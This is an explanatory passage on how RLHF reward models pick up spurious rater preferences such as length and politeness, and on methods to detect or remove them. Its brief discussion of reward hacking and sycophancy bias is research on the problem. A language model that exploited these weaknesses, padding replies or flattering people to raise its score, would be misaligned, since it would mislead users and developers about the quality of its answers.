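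For a reward model, each rater group could serve as an environment. In the two-group example, directness raises the score in one group and lowers it in the other, so the method would discard it. Accuracy and length have the same weights in both groups, so it would keep both. The method could detect that colour was spurious because its relationship to the label varied between environments, but it would miss a weakness that all raters share, such as a preference for length.

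Changing the mix of replies wouldn't help either. Length causes these raters' choices, whereas colour only accompanied the right answer in the digit data. If developers made accurate replies long in one environment and short in another, raters would still choose by $2a+\ell$ in both, and the method would keep length again. The environments would have to change the raters' circumstances instead. Developers could warn some raters that a few replies contain padding, or give them more time. If the weight on length then fell from 1 to 0.1 while the weight on accuracy stayed at 2, invariant learning would drop length because its weight differed between environments.

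Strict invariance can also reject too much. A third group that also valued accuracy, but at 1.5 instead of 2, would violate the condition, and so would a group that chose less carefully. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld et al., 2020) shows that even in simple linear settings the method can fail unless there are more environments than misleading features. A few rater groups are therefore unlikely to be enough environments for text, which has a great many misleading features.

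### Changing the length and nothing else

Length is a particular concern because Prasann Singhal and colleagues found, in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF in their experiments. *ODIN* (2024), by Lichang Chen and colleagues, gives the reward model two outputs, one trained to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. Developers discard the length output before they train the language model. The researchers report that this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), Chaoqi Wang and colleagues penalise a reward model when its learned representation of replies varies with an irrelevant property. They tested this on several biases, including length and sycophancy.

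Removing a score's correlation with length can make the score penalise length. Suppose accuracy ($a$) and length ($\ell$) have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, because careful answers tend to run longer. The score $2a$ ignores length but is still correlated with it. Subtracting length gives $2a-\ell$, which is uncorrelated with length but penalises it as heavily as the raters had rewarded it. A model trained on that score would always prefer the shorter of two equally accurate replies.

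An experiment that varies length while holding content fixed avoids this problem. Suppose every accurate reply in the original data was also one unit longer than the inaccurate reply it was compared with. Three different shared scores would then fit those data equally well, and two new kinds of comparison would distinguish them.

| Shared score | Accurate and longer, against inaccurate | Longer wording, same content | Accurate, against inaccurate of the same length |
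|---|---|---|---|
| $3a$ | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| $2a+\ell$ | 95% | 73% | 88% |
| $3\ell$ | 95% | 95% | 50% |

If raters in both groups choose the padded copy 73 per cent of the time, length has a weight of 1, and developers can subtract its contribution from the shared score without changing that of accuracy. They could not have learned this weight from any amount of the original kind of data.

It is hard to change a reply's length without changing anything else. Padding can make a reply sound less confident, and trimming can remove an example that somebody needed. Researchers should therefore use several rewrites of each reply and have other people check that the rewrites contain the same information. They should test accuracy in the same way, for example by replacing a correct dose with a wrong one and changing nothing else. If raters then choose each reply half the time, their apparent shared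 concern for accuracy was only a shared preference for replies that sound accurate.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), by Pragya Srivastava and colleagues, automates much of this. A language model lists the qualities that ought to matter for a question and rewrites replies to change one of them at a time. The training data also include pairs of replies that differ mainly in other ways, and these are labelled as ties. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, rose by up to 5.4 per cent. But the list of qualities comes from the language model, so the method can't show that raters themselves would dismiss the rest.

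Controlled comparisons can also show when a reward model relies on politeness. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on social situations from 19 cultures, then wrote three replies of similar length, style and fluency to each test situation. One followed the local norm, one was vague, and one politely recommended the opposite of the norm. At a farewell in a German workplace, for example, the norm is to open a gift in front of the people who gave it, and the third reply suggested thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private. General reward models scored that reply higher, while the specialised model favoured opening the gift in front of the givers. Across the test, general models were often good at rejecting vague replies but less reliable at rejecting polite replies that broke the norm.

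The result is useful evidence that general reward models can reward a courteous tone as if it were appropriate conduct. It doesn't establish what Germans prefer, because a GPT model given the written norm supplied both the training labels for the specialised model and the scores for the researchers' own benchmark. Human judges agreed with the GPT model's scores about as well as they agreed with one another. An outside benchmark gives some independent support. When each reward model picked the best of 16 replies, Yuan and colleagues' larger model scored 60.2, against 56.9 for random selection, and all seven general reward models did worse than random. Even so, the specialised model has learned local conventions, and a rule about when to open gifts is close to a textbook case of accidental agreement within one group.

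### Predictions for people who were never asked

A convincing test of the shared score would use it to predict the judgements of a population absent from training. No test so far quite does this. InstructGPT's held-out raters came through the same recruitment channels as its training raters, and Barreto and colleagues' new raters were synthetic. Fitting personal weights also makes the test too easy, because if the model sees 10 or 30 of a newcomer's choices before predicting the rest, its accuracy may come from those weights. The prediction has to use the shared score alone, without any comparisons from the new population.

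Researchers could train on several populations, freeze the shared score, and publish its predictions. They would then recruit people who speak another language and have rarely used chatbots, and check that the questions mean the same thing to them. The predictions should beat a score based on response length alone. Researchers should also measure how well people in the new population predict one another, since no model can be expected to do much better. One new country is a single test, however many of its residents take part, so it would be better to repeat the test across ten populations, leaving out a different one each time.

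A reward model can predict people's choices accurately and still include a weakness they share. In the two-group example, if people in the new population are also swayed by length, 73 per cent of them choose a long, inaccurate reply over a short, accurate one. The uncorrected score $2a+\ell$ predicts this exactly. The corrected score $2a$ predicts that 88 per cent will choose the accurate reply, so it looks much worse, even though it leaves out the weakness for length.

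The researchers would therefore have to go back to the same people, point out the error and the padding, and ask them to judge again in private. If most now choose the accurate reply and call their first choice a mistake, they have endorsed the corrected score. A second group should judge again without any new information, to show how many people change their minds anyway. A third should first read the best available case for the long reply, to test whether people endorse whatever they have just read, in which case their choices wouldn't count as endorsement. If 20 per cent still choose the long reply after learning about the error, and 70 per cent do after only looking again, the information accounts for about 50 percentage points of the change.

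The gentler reply to the cancer patient could fail this test. People in the new population might read and understand the case for going slowly and still want the figures first. That would suggest the original 90 votes depended a good deal on local manners.

People should also write down their reasons before they see anyone else's. Without those reasons, nobody could tell a real agreement from a spurious one, like the refusal to help with the leaked documents, because the shared score could predict both equally well.
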